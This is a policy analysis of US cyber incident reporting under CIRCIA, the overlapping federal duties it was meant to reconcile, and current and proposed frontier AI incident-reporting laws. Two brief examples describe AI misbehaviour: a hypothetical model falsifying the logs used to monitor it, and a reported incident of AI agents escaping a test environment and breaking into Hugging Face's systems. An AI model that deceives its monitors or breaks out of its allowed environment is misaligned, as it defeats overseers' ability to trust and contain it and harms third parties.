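# Cyber incident reporting under CIRCIA and what it suggests for a single national AI incident-reporting channel

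## What cyber incident reporting is and what CIRCIA requires

Cyber incident reporting rules require organizations to notify a government office, within a set time, of a serious attack on their computer systems. The United States has dozens of these rules, many specific to one industry. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), a federal law that President Biden signed on 15 March 2022, covers all 16 sectors that the government classes as critical infrastructure, including energy, banking, healthcare, water and transport. Reports under CIRCIA go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that coordinates efforts to protect critical infrastructure against cyberattack.

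Congress also wanted CIRCIA to help coordinate the reporting duties that already existed, which is why the law interests people outside cybersecurity. A single national channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI systems would serve a similar purpose.

### What a report is for

Governments collect incident reports mainly to warn other potential victims, help the victim, learn from many cases at once, and hold companies to account for their conduct. The law firm Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) includes the first three in its summary of CIRCIA's aims. Accountability matters more in laws that protect consumers and investors, such as state laws that require companies to disclose data breaches.

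These purposes call for different reports. Suppose a hospital's staff discover that intruders came in through a flaw in its remote-access software, which thousands of other organizations also run. To warn those organizations, CISA needs a report the same day that names the software. The report can be a few lines long and wrong in places, and the other organizations don't need the hospital's name. To help the hospital, CISA needs to know just as quickly which systems are down and whom to call, but nobody outside the response needs that information.

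An analyst studying a year of hospital attacks wants a full account written weeks later, once investigators know how the intruders got in and which defenses failed. A regulator asking whether the hospital ignored a known flaw wants names and dates, and patients may want the answer made public. Because the hospital's lawyers can foresee that publicity, they will probably advise saying as little as possible in the first report, which would make it a poor warning.

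In its proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), CISA observed that existing reporting duties concerned with national or economic security tend to have shorter deadlines and almost always require a report to a federal agency. Duties concerned with privacy or consumer protection often require notice to the affected individuals instead, or as well. One company can owe both kinds of report. According to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, cleared defense contractors have 72 hours to report a cyber incident to the Department of War, while publicly traded companies have four days from their own determination to file a disclosure with the Securities and Exchange Commission. A cleared contractor that is publicly traded would have to meet both deadlines and write for two quite different readers.

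CIRCIA has no statement of purpose, so CISA had to infer one from the text and the legislative history. Companies pressed it to do so when it asked for comments in September 2022. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, replied that industry could say little about reporting thresholds until it knew what CISA hoped to accomplish with the reports. Another commenter, G. Rattray, pointed out that a system for characterizing threats would need different reporting requirements from one for understanding vulnerabilities.

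CISA concluded that the law's main purpose was to protect national security, economic security, and public health and safety. Under that heading it listed narrower aims:

- analyzing trends and attackers' methods
- finding vulnerabilities and assessing countermeasures
- giving early warning
- helping victims respond and recover
- supporting federal efforts to disrupt attackers
- improving resilience, partly through research

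CISA drew two design principles from this list. One was to collect many reports from many sectors, because a handful cannot show whether an attack is isolated or part of a campaign. The agency quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who had told a Senate committee in 2021 that threat intelligence is "always about connecting dots" and that the dots were spread across different organizations. Many commenters warned that CISA would receive more reports than it could handle. CISA answered that technology and good procedures could manage the volume, and that it was more worried about receiving too few reports than too many. That answer is a forecast, since no company has yet had to file a report under CIRCIA.

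The other principle was speed, because a warning helps only those the attackers have not yet reached. CISA accepted that fast reporting can take staff away from the response and that early findings often turn out to be wrong. As a compromise, it chose an early first report with later corrections.

To help analysts learn across incidents, reports need to describe attacks in consistent terms. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) describes the version of the voluntary reporting form that CISA released on 9 November 2026, which uses the MITRE ATT&CK framework, a standard vocabulary for attackers' methods. This lets analysts compare reports and find links between incidents that look unrelated, though it probably does little to help the victim on the day of the attack.

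CIRCIA largely treats a company that reports an incident as the victim of someone else's act. CISA's list of aims does not include holding the reporting company accountable. With limited exceptions, the statute also bars governments from regulating a company based on information they obtained solely from its report to CISA. Senator Rob Portman, one of the law's sponsors, did speak of holding "bad actors accountable", but he meant the attackers.

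### What prompted the law

The gap that CIRCIA addresses was known before the attacks usually credited with prompting the law. In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, an advisory body created by Congress, reported that the government needed comprehensive data to detect coordinated attacks. CISA notes that the federal government then had no mandate to collect such data reliably at the necessary scale. Federal civilian agencies already had to report their own incidents to CISA within one hour of discovery. But the government historically relied on voluntary cooperation from private companies, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026).

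Attackers in the SolarWinds breach compromised a software product called Orion and, through it, the organizations that used it. In 2021, criminals broke into Colonial Pipeline's network, and the company shut down more than 5,500 miles of pipeline. Fuel prices rose and parts of the East Coast ran short of gasoline, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters & Portman Landmark Provision Requiring Critical Infrastructure to Report Cyber-Attacks*. That summer, an attack on JBS, the country's largest beef supplier, closed plants and threatened meat supplies.

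Roll Call's *Senate passes bill to mandate reporting of cyberattacks* (2022) presented the bill as Congress's response to a series of attacks that included SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline. Federal agencies had struggled to work out who else might be affected and how to stop the attacks from spreading. Roll Call also reported that congressional investigators found victims often did not know which agency to alert, with some calling the FBI and others the Treasury Department. Naming one recipient for reports deals with that confusion, while a legal duty to report deals with the separate problem that the government was not hearing about enough attacks.

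Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 seems to have sped up the law but not inspired it, since the House forerunner, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2021* (2021), dates from September 2021. The Senate passed a package containing the reporting measure on 1 March 2022, and its sponsors, Portman and Senator Gary Peters, argued that Russia might retaliate against American networks for U.S. support of Ukraine. The final text combined House and Senate bills with some new language, as Hunton's *Cyber Incident Reporting Language in Omnibus Bill Headed to President Biden's Desk* (2022) explains, and Congress passed it as part of a government spending bill. The same bill gave CISA roughly $2.6 billion, about $300 million more than the administration had requested, The Record reported.

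### What the statute requires

CIRCIA is codified in sections 681 to 681g of title 6 of the U.S. Code, under the heading *Cyber Incident Reporting* (2022). Its reach depends on two definitions that Congress left for CISA to complete by regulation. A "covered entity" is an organization in a critical infrastructure sector that meets criteria CISA is to set. A "covered cyber incident" is a substantial cyber incident that a covered entity experiences and that meets further criteria in the same regulation. Congress itself specified that an event does not count as a cyber incident if it puts systems or data in imminent danger without actually jeopardizing them.

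A covered entity must report a covered cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. The 72 hours start only once the company forms that belief, so it does not miss the deadline if an attack goes unnoticed for a month or if staff have yet to look into a first alarm. CISA expects that companies may need some limited time for preliminary analysis before reaching that belief. The statute forbids CISA to require the report before the 72 hours are up.

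In a ransomware attack, criminals typically lock up a victim's data and demand money. A company that pays must report the payment within 24 hours, even if the attack is too small to be a covered cyber incident. The deadline runs from the payment, which is much easier to date than the moment a company reasonably believes a covered incident has occurred. The report must include, where applicable, the amount, the payment instructions and details such as the virtual currency address. The statute also directs CISA to work with other agencies to track ransom payments, which probably explains the shorter deadline, because money gets harder to follow as it moves. If a company suffers a covered incident and pays within the first 72 hours, it can combine the two reports.

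After the first report, the company must "promptly" send a supplemental report whenever substantial new or different information becomes available, or if it later pays a ransom. This obligation lasts until the company notifies CISA that the incident is over and has been fully mitigated and resolved. Supplemental reports are meant to let companies provide an early warning to those who need it and a reliable account to analysts later. The hypothetical hospital could name the suspect software in its first report and explain how its defenses failed in a later one.

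The required contents also mix the purposes. An incident report must describe the affected systems, the likely dates and the effect on operations, and give contact details so that CISA can reach the victim. Where applicable, it must also cover the vulnerabilities the attackers exploited, the defenses in place, the attackers' methods, anything that identifies them, and the kinds of information they took. The statute requires this information only "to the extent applicable and available", which matters because a victim may still lack much of it on the third day of an attack.

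Companies must also preserve relevant data. They may have a law firm, an insurer or an incident response company file the report for them, but they remain responsible for it. If a company appears not to have reported, CISA can ask it for information and then issue a subpoena.

CIRCIA also imposes duties on CISA. It must review incoming reports immediately for signs of a continuing threat and send anonymized warnings to those who can use them. Within 24 hours, it must make each report available to the appropriate federal agencies, including those that oversee the victim's sector. It must publish aggregated findings every quarter, without identifying victims, and brief congressional leaders and the homeland security committees every month. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an incident is likely to cause demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy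 or public health, CISA must also review the incident and share ways to prevent similar ones.

The Secretary also leads the Cyber Incident Reporting Council, a group of federal agencies that coordinates and harmonizes federal reporting duties. The U.S. Code gives the Council no new regulatory power and leaves every existing agency's authority over cybersecurity intact. The Council can therefore recommend that a regulator change its deadline or form, but it can't order the change. A company that already reports to another federal regulator must continue to do so. It may be exempt only from the extra report to CISA, and only if the two reports are similar and the agencies have an agreement.

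CIRCIA became law in 2022, but its reporting requirements bind private companies only from the dates set in CISA's final rule. Congress gave CISA two years to publish a proposed rule and another 18 months to issue the final one. CISA published the proposed rule on 4 April 2024, then missed the deadline for the final version. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) notes that the final rule will determine who must report, which incidents count and when compliance begins; CISA estimated that the proposed version would cover about 316,000 organizations.

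The rule is not yet in force. According to MeriTalk, it was still under White House review and unpublished on 11 November 2026. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives its effective date as "likely in early 2027".

Congress and CISA made these choices with outside attacks on a company's computers in mind. A company that builds frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, might instead have to report on its own product's behavior, which would make it harder to regard the company simply as a victim. Which of CIRCIA's choices would carry over to such companies?

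## The overlapping cyber reporting duties CIRCIA was meant to reconcile

Congress asked the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Cyber Incident Reporting Council to list the existing reporting duties, which officials needed before they could align them. More than 30 departments and agencies joined the Council, which first met in July 2022, and DHS then had 180 days to report to Congress. DHS delivered *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government* on 19 September 2023, eight months late. Officials blamed the time agencies took to review and clear the text, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency.

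### What the Council found

The Council counted 45 federal reporting requirements in force, administered by 22 agencies, and seven more that agencies had proposed. In its summary of the findings, *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023), the law firm Wiley noted that DHS mentioned state breach laws only briefly. All 50 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, Guam and the Virgin Islands also require companies to report or disclose at least some data breaches.

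Most of the federal duties apply to one industry or one kind of organization. In its proposed rule, CISA described the main ones:

- Operators of commercial nuclear reactors report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.
- Phone companies report large outages, including those that cyberattacks cause, to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).
- Medical device makers tell the Food and Drug Administration when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, and a cyberattack is only one possible cause.
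- Banks, credit unions and trading venues report to whichever financial regulators oversee them.
- Certain electric grid companies report to both CISA and an industry information-sharing center, and some energy companies also owe a report to the Department of Energy.
- Cloud providers with federal security approval report to the office that runs the approval program, to CISA and to the affected agency.

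Some of these duties cover much more than cyberattacks, which makes them harder to align. The FCC wants to know when 911 calls are failing, whatever the cause. If it adopted a separate definition and form for cyber incidents, a phone company might have to work out whether an attack caused an outage before knowing which form to use.

DHS called requirements duplicative when they make an organization report the same incident to more than one federal agency. The problem is a little wider than that, because DHS's own examples include communications companies that must file two reports on one incident with the FCC alone.

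The requirements also differed in their thresholds and deadlines. Agencies interpreted threshold terms such as "substantial loss", "disruption" and "serious impact" differently, and they disagreed on whether an event counts while the company is still investigating it. According to Wiley, deadlines ranged from one hour to 60 days, and some rules used only words such as "promptly". GAO noted that some rules require a report "immediately" while others allow until the end of the calendar year.

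GAO sorted the required contents of incident reports into five categories: who is reporting, what the incident affected, who attacked, how individuals can protect themselves, and what the organization has done in response. Agencies collected this information through web portals, file transfer systems and email. Having several systems gives the government a fallback if one fails, but makes the data harder to combine and analyze.

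### One attack on a hospital company

Suppose a publicly traded company that runs hospitals in Texas discovers ransomware on a Monday, day 0. The attackers have encrypted patient records, and several hospitals are turning ambulances away. The company pays the ransom on Friday, day 4. The following Monday, day 7, its executives conclude that the attack is material, meaning roughly that a reasonable investor would consider it important. On day 20, investigators establish that the attackers also copied the records of 40,000 Texas patients.

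The table applies the rules now in force, plus CIRCIA as CISA proposed it. CIRCIA would very likely cover the company, since Infosecurity Magazine explains that the proposal includes hospitals among the categories that must report regardless of size. The health privacy duty comes from the Breach Notification Rule, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces under HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law. The table uses Texas as an example because state laws vary.

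| Duty | Trigger | Time allowed | Due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA incident report (proposed) | Reasonable belief that a covered cyber incident has occurred (day 0) | 72 hours | Day 3 | CISA |
| CIRCIA ransom payment report (proposed) | Payment (day 4) | 24 hours | Day 5 | CISA |
| Securities disclosure on Form 8-K | Company determines that the incident is material (day 7) | Four business days | Day 11 | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the public |
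| Texas breach law, notice to the state | Company determines that a breach occurred (day 20) | As soon as practicable, 30 days at most | Day 50 | Texas attorney general |
| HIPAA Breach Notification Rule | Discovery of a breach of health information (day 0 on a cautious reading) | Without unreasonable delay, 60 days at most | Day 60 | Patients, HHS and the news media |
| Texas breach law, notice to individuals | Company determines that a breach occurred (day 20) | Without unreasonable delay, 60 days at most | Day 80 | Affected people |

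The six deadlines run from five different events, and the company has some control over when one of those events happens. The SEC's deadline runs from when executives decide that the attack is material. They must decide without unreasonable delay, but nobody outside the company can say exactly when they should have done so.

The HIPAA and Texas deadlines for reporting the theft of the records effectively start on different dates. HHS presumes that ransomware which encrypts patient records has caused a breach, unless the hospital can show a low probability that the attackers compromised the information. A careful lawyer would therefore count HIPAA's 60 days from day 0. The Texas deadline starts to run only when the company determines that a breach has occurred, which in this case takes another 20 days.

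By the time investigators discover the theft, three of the deadlines have passed, and the company has described the attack to CISA and its investors without mentioning stolen records. It would have to send CISA a supplemental report and probably amend its securities filing.

A few of the duties are fairly compatible. HIPAA requires companies to notify patients by day 60, before the Texas deadline, so one carefully written letter could probably satisfy both laws. But a company with patients in ten states would have to check each state's law before sending it.

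### How much the overlap costs

In July 2026, GAO made a broader count for *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026). It identified 117 cybersecurity regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations, 80 of which contained a total of at least 125 reporting requirements. Cybersecurity Dive reports that GAO also counted rules requiring companies to submit security plans or audit results, so the higher total does not mean that the Council's 45 duties had nearly tripled in three years.

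Some overlaps are large. According to GAO, DHS acknowledged that the CIRCIA proposal might duplicate one or more of 15 existing incident-reporting regulations in the financial sector. About 72,000 defense contractors that CIRCIA would cover already report to the Pentagon, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That is more than a fifth of the organizations CISA expected the proposed rule to cover.

The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director has warned that overlapping rules can lead to conflicting guidance, inconsistencies, redundant work and higher compliance costs, according to HSToday's *GAO: Federal Cybersecurity Rules Create Potentially Duplicative Reporting Requirements Across Critical Sectors*. Some industry representatives also described redundant work in GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations: Additional Industry Perspectives*, published in March 2026. Their requests included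 consistent incident reporting across federal agencies and measurable ways to judge whether cybersecurity mandates work (CU Times, 2026).

This evidence is much stronger on whether the duties overlap than on how much extra work the overlap creates. GAO's auditors compared the texts of regulations and called the overlaps "potentially duplicative". Industry representatives described their own experience, and they have an interest in lighter rules. Neither source shows how often a company files two reports on one incident or how many extra hours that takes.

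Filling in forms is probably a small part of the work. The current version of CISA's voluntary form takes an estimated 30 minutes, including the time to gather the information, according to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026). At that rate, the hospital company could complete all six notices in about three hours. It is harder to decide which duties apply, when each deadline began to run, and whether six accounts written at different times contradict one another. The same few people may have to do this while also trying to get the hospitals running again. Emil Sayegh, chief executive of the cybersecurity company CyberSheath, told Infosecurity Magazine that sending several forms to different recipients is the last thing a company needs at that point.

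CISA's cost estimate also supports this. The agency expected the proposed rule to cost industry $1.4 billion over 11 years. The largest cost was initially learning the rule, followed by preserving data and records, and then reporting. If CISA has the order right, companies might save more from a definition they need to learn only once than from a shared form.

Defenders of separate duties reply that the duties serve different purposes, and the hospital example partly supports this. CISA has no use for a list of patients, and patients have little need to know which software the attackers exploited.

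DHS accepted a version of this argument. It grouped the duties that mainly protect privacy, consumers or investors separately, and left data breach requirements out of its model definition of a reportable incident.

Different purposes do not explain all of the duplication, though. They give a phone company no obvious reason to send the FCC two reports on one incident, and they don't explain why several security agencies need to ask in different words which systems are down. *One report, many missions*, an opinion article in SC Media, proposes that a company send one complete report to CISA, which would pass it to the other agencies entitled to see it. Those agencies could then ask the company for anything else their missions require.

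That arrangement would move the work of distributing reports from the victim to the government. It would help most where several federal agencies need the same facts, as after an attack on a bank or a power company. The hospital company would gain less, because it would still need to send letters to its patients and make a public filing for its investors.

### What the Council recommended and what came of it

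DHS's report made eight recommendations to federal agencies and three requests to Congress. Most of the recommendations proposed models that agencies could adopt wherever practicable, with exceptions allowed.

The model definition would make an incident reportable if it led, or could reasonably lead, to any of four results:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in a network
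- disruption of the organization's business or services
- exposure of the personal information of a significant number of people
- potential disruption of other critical infrastructure

According to GAO, CISA tried to use this definition in its proposed rule, but it counted only incidents that had caused harm, as CISA (2024) explained in a summary of the proposal. CISA was supposed to lead by example, yet it adopted only part of the model, in a rule that is not yet in force.

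The model deadline is 72 hours after an organization reasonably believes that a reportable incident has occurred. DHS suggested a shorter deadline for attacks that disrupt critical national functions and a longer one for losses of personal information that don't affect operations. It also wanted agencies to describe their reporting triggers in objective terms. CIRCIA sets the same 72-hour deadline, but Congress enacted it in 2022, before the Council had met. The SEC adopted its four-day rule in July 2023, two months before DHS published its advice. Wiley considered the SEC rule at odds with most other reporting duties and thought the DHS report might have come too late to affect it.

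Another recommendation would let companies delay public notice when it might tip off an attacker during an investigation or endanger national security. The Attorney General or another appropriate law enforcement official would have to request the delay, and could extend it by up to 30 days at a time. The SEC's rule already allowed a narrower delay, which requires the Attorney General to find a substantial risk to national security or public safety. In the hospital example, such a delay could postpone the day 11 public filing but not the day 3 confidential report to CISA.

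DHS also proposed a model reporting form, which agencies could use at least for the first report, and CISA drew on it for its proposed rule. DHS asked agencies to study ways to streamline how they receive and share reports. One option was a single web portal, which TechTarget's *DHS Tackles Cyber Incident Reporting Inconsistencies With Report to Congress* highlighted. In 2024, GAO found less progress on sharing. Agencies were still passing reports to CISA by hand, and CISA regarded an automated system as a new project that its budget did not cover.

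CISA has its own portal, and its revised questionnaire of November 2026 removes some duplicate questions. Companies can save a draft, track a report and follow up with CISA. But MeriTalk points out that the update changes no existing reporting requirement, so a company that uses the portal must still file wherever else it owes a report.

The remaining recommendations were more modest. DHS wanted agencies to accept supplemental reports, which CIRCIA already requires from covered entities, and to agree on the meaning of terms such as "initial report" and "notification". It also asked agencies to coordinate before contacting a victim, so that a company in the middle of a crisis would not have to answer the same questions from several officials.

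Nearly three years after DHS published the Council's recommendations, GAO found that agencies had not fully implemented them, according to Wiley's *GAO Confirms Cyber Reporting Burdens as CIRCIA Rules Loom*. GAO also found delays, pauses and inactivity in several other efforts to align cybersecurity reporting. The ideas that have progressed furthest, such as the 72-hour clock and supplemental reports, seem to be the ones Congress had already put into CIRCIA. Agencies appear to have let much of the rest stall without openly rejecting it.

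In its requests to Congress, DHS asked for laws that would:

- remove legal barriers to harmonization, partly by authorizing agencies to adopt the model definition, clock and form
- give agencies the authority and money to collect and share a common set of data about incidents
- exempt incident information from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act and protect any legal privileges that apply to it

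CIRCIA had already granted the exemption for reports to CISA, and DHS wanted similar protection for reports to the rest of the government. In 2026 industry representatives were still asking for an interagency group to align cybersecurity rules, even though the Council had been such a group for incident reporting since 2022. This suggests they saw little benefit in a Council without the power to change anything.

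Progress has been slow largely because the Council lacks power. According to Federal News Network, its next task after the report was to help agencies assess "the feasibility of adopting" the recommendations. Independent regulators such as the SEC and the FCC kept their own rules.

Even an agency willing to change its rule could face obstacles. The American Public Power Association lists legal barriers, limited authority, and procedural and resource burdens among those DHS identified. As an example of a legal barrier, Congress set HIPAA's 60-day limit for health breaches in a 2009 statute, so HHS cannot give hospitals longer even if the Council favors it. An agency that does have the authority to change its rule usually has to publish a proposal and consider public comments first, which could mean 22 separate proceedings for the 22 agencies.

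A designer of an AI reporting channel has reason to settle the common definition and deadline early, before agencies write rules they would later have to revise. When the Council started work, dozens of cyber reporting duties were already in force.

Successive administrations have kept calling for harmonization. A White House memorandum directed DHS to plan for more consistent cybersecurity regulations as part of a national infrastructure plan due by April 2025, according to GAO's testimony *Cybersecurity*. The HIPAA Journal's *GAO Report Identifies Potentially Duplicative Cyber Reporting Requirements for Critical Infrastructure* notes that the Trump administration's March 2026 cybersecurity strategy made harmonization a priority again. In September 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final CIRCIA rule into existing requirements,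 according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). CISA has not yet published the rule, so companies cannot yet check that claim.

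## The AI incident reporting duties that exist or are proposed

Frontier AI has far fewer incident reporting duties than cybersecurity. In the United States, only California's duty is in force, and duties in New York and Illinois begin on 1 January 2027. Members of Congress have drafted three federal versions. The European Union has a reporting duty for the most powerful models. There are also a few voluntary reporting arrangements.

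### State laws

Under the reporting section of California's SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces, frontier developers (the companies that train the largest AI models) must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

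The report can be very short. The state asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model (use inside the company rather than by customers). Members of the public can report incidents through the same mechanism. Large developers also have a confidential route for submitting summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use. Those summaries are separate from incident reports and cover periods when nothing has gone wrong.

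New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that her amendments brought it closer to California's law but left it with a much shorter reporting deadline. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. Reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. The office can write its own rules and may consider requiring more information after an incident.

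Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to report an incident to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours of having grounds for a reasonable belief that it occurred. The law takes effect on the same day as New York's, although large developers have until 2028 to publish safety frameworks and begin annual outside audits. The Daily Herald reports that no other state had required such audits and that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

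All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The urgent report goes to whichever authority suits the incident, such as a police force or a public safety agency, which may not be the office that receives ordinary reports. The developer therefore has to choose the recipient during the emergency, a problem similar to the one victims of cyberattacks had before CIRCIA.

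Arnold and Llerena (2026) report in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the three state laws define "critical safety incident" identically, which is the most useful finding for anyone hoping to harmonize these duties. New York and California also use the same definition of catastrophic risk and mandate identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The states differ mainly in their deadlines, their recipients and what happens after the first report.

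Suppose a developer's security staff find on Monday 1 March 2027 that one of its frontier models has been falsifying the logs they use to monitor it, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer would have to report this to New York and Illinois by Thursday 4 March and to California by 16 March. All three states require much the same facts, so a lawyer and an engineer could write one page and send it to four offices, two of them in Illinois. The hospital company in the earlier example had to write six notices for several different kinds of reader.

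Agencies can interpret the same words differently. Federal cyber agencies did so with terms such as "substantial loss", and an emergency management office, a financial regulator and an attorney general could easily disagree about what counts as "loss of control" of a model. The deadlines also start at slightly different points. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, which may require more certainty than the reasonable belief that starts the reporting period in the other two states.

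All three laws allow a developer to file an amended report after the first but do not require it, whereas CIRCIA requires supplemental reports. A developer in any of these states could file a few vague sentences and leave them uncorrected unless officials asked for more. New York could use its rulemaking power to close this gap in its own law.

Each state must also publish anonymized, aggregated findings every year. California begins in January 2027, New York in January 2028 and Illinois by January 2029.

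### The European duty

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", its term for the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The detailed deadlines are in a code of practice that the AI Office published on 10 July 2025. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* describes the code as a voluntary tool that helps providers show they are meeting their legal obligations. A provider that declines to sign the code must still report serious incidents under the Act.

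The code's deadlines depend on the kind of harm. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists a deadline of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Other harms, such as serious damage to a person's health, have their own deadline. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the two days run from when the signatory becomes aware of the incident, and that a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the disruption is enough.

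Signatories must also update their reports regularly, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, adds that the Commission expects providers to track relevant information before an incident occurs, because evidence of what led up to it may be lost or overwritten by the time they notice it. The incident reporting sections of the American state laws contain no comparable instruction.

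The European system demands faster reporting and more follow-up, but it is less settled on what to report. Latham & Watkins note that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents, which gives providers some leeway. An American developer that sells its models in Europe would have to apply the European test as well as the one the states share, and an event could be reportable under only one of them.

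### Federal proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would require all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. The reporting duty would expire after three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a 269-page text that also covers subjects such as the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release, and the sponsors had not formally introduced it when DLA Piper wrote the next day.

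On 23 July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as H.R. 9925, with Trahan and the same four other members who had backed the June draft. It keeps a federal recipient for reports but assigns the role to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A developer would have 72 hours to report after learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, a trigger that nearly matches the Illinois wording. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

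State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* shows that the bill's limits on state law are aimed at the California, New York and Illinois statutes, so the federal report would replace the state ones. The summary mentions no expiry date like the one in the June draft.

H.R. 9925 went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee the day it was introduced. In early September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action.

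The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas dated 23 June 2026, would give developers seven days to send the Secretary of Commerce a detailed description of an incident. The Secretary would have to set a shorter deadline for imminent or continuing dangers. Developers would have to file supplemental reports, as under CIRCIA. They would also have to report some dangerous capabilities and near misses, which the state laws largely leave out.

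Moran's bill also resembles CIRCIA in leaving its coverage to regulation. The Secretary would have 180 days to decide which models and developers it covers, and a developer could not be sure that it had to report until the regulation was final. Congress left similar questions to CISA in 2022, with a much longer timetable, and companies are still waiting for the answer. The FRONTIER Act avoids some of the risk of delay by setting its threshold in the statute, at more than 10^26 computing operations used in training, but the Under Secretary would still need to set up a reporting mechanism within 180 days.

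The table gives the ordinary deadlines and leaves out the faster reports for imminent danger.

| Law or bill | Latest status found | Who reports | Clock | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
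| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duty in force; code voluntary | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure disruption and 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | EU AI Office |
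| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, not introduced (June 2026) | Frontier developers | None given in DLA Piper's summary | Director of CAISI |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | House bill text dated 23 June 2026 | Developers that the Secretary of Commerce designates | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief | Secretary of Commerce |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | In House committees (September 2026) | Frontier developers | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

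The federal proposals name different officials to receive AI incident reports, but all of those officials are in the Department of Commerce. None of the proposals would send the reports to CISA. If CIRCIA's final rule covers an AI developer, that developer could therefore have to file separate reports with CISA and Commerce about the same attack on its computers.

### Voluntary arrangements

Frontier developers already exchange some safety information voluntarily, through a channel run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop there, lists what the channel covers: vulnerabilities such as ways to bypass a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and capabilities that could cause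 large-scale harm. The Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

The slides separate three activities that people often discuss together:

- Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, meant to help everyone learn and prevent harm.
- Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority, within a set time, that a qualifying incident has occurred.
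- Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it as it unfolds.

Arnold and Llerena describe a July 2026 incident in which AI agents built on OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Shutting down the agents and repairing the damage was incident response. Telling other developers how the agents got out would be information sharing, and formally notifying a state office would be incident reporting.

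CIRCIA combines parts of all three, because CISA must use the reports to send anonymized warnings and the law's aims include helping victims recover. The state AI laws are closer to pure reporting. State offices receive and review reports and may share them with other parts of government, but they have no duty to warn other developers. If Congress wants a national channel to provide warnings, it will need to assign that duty to an office explicitly.

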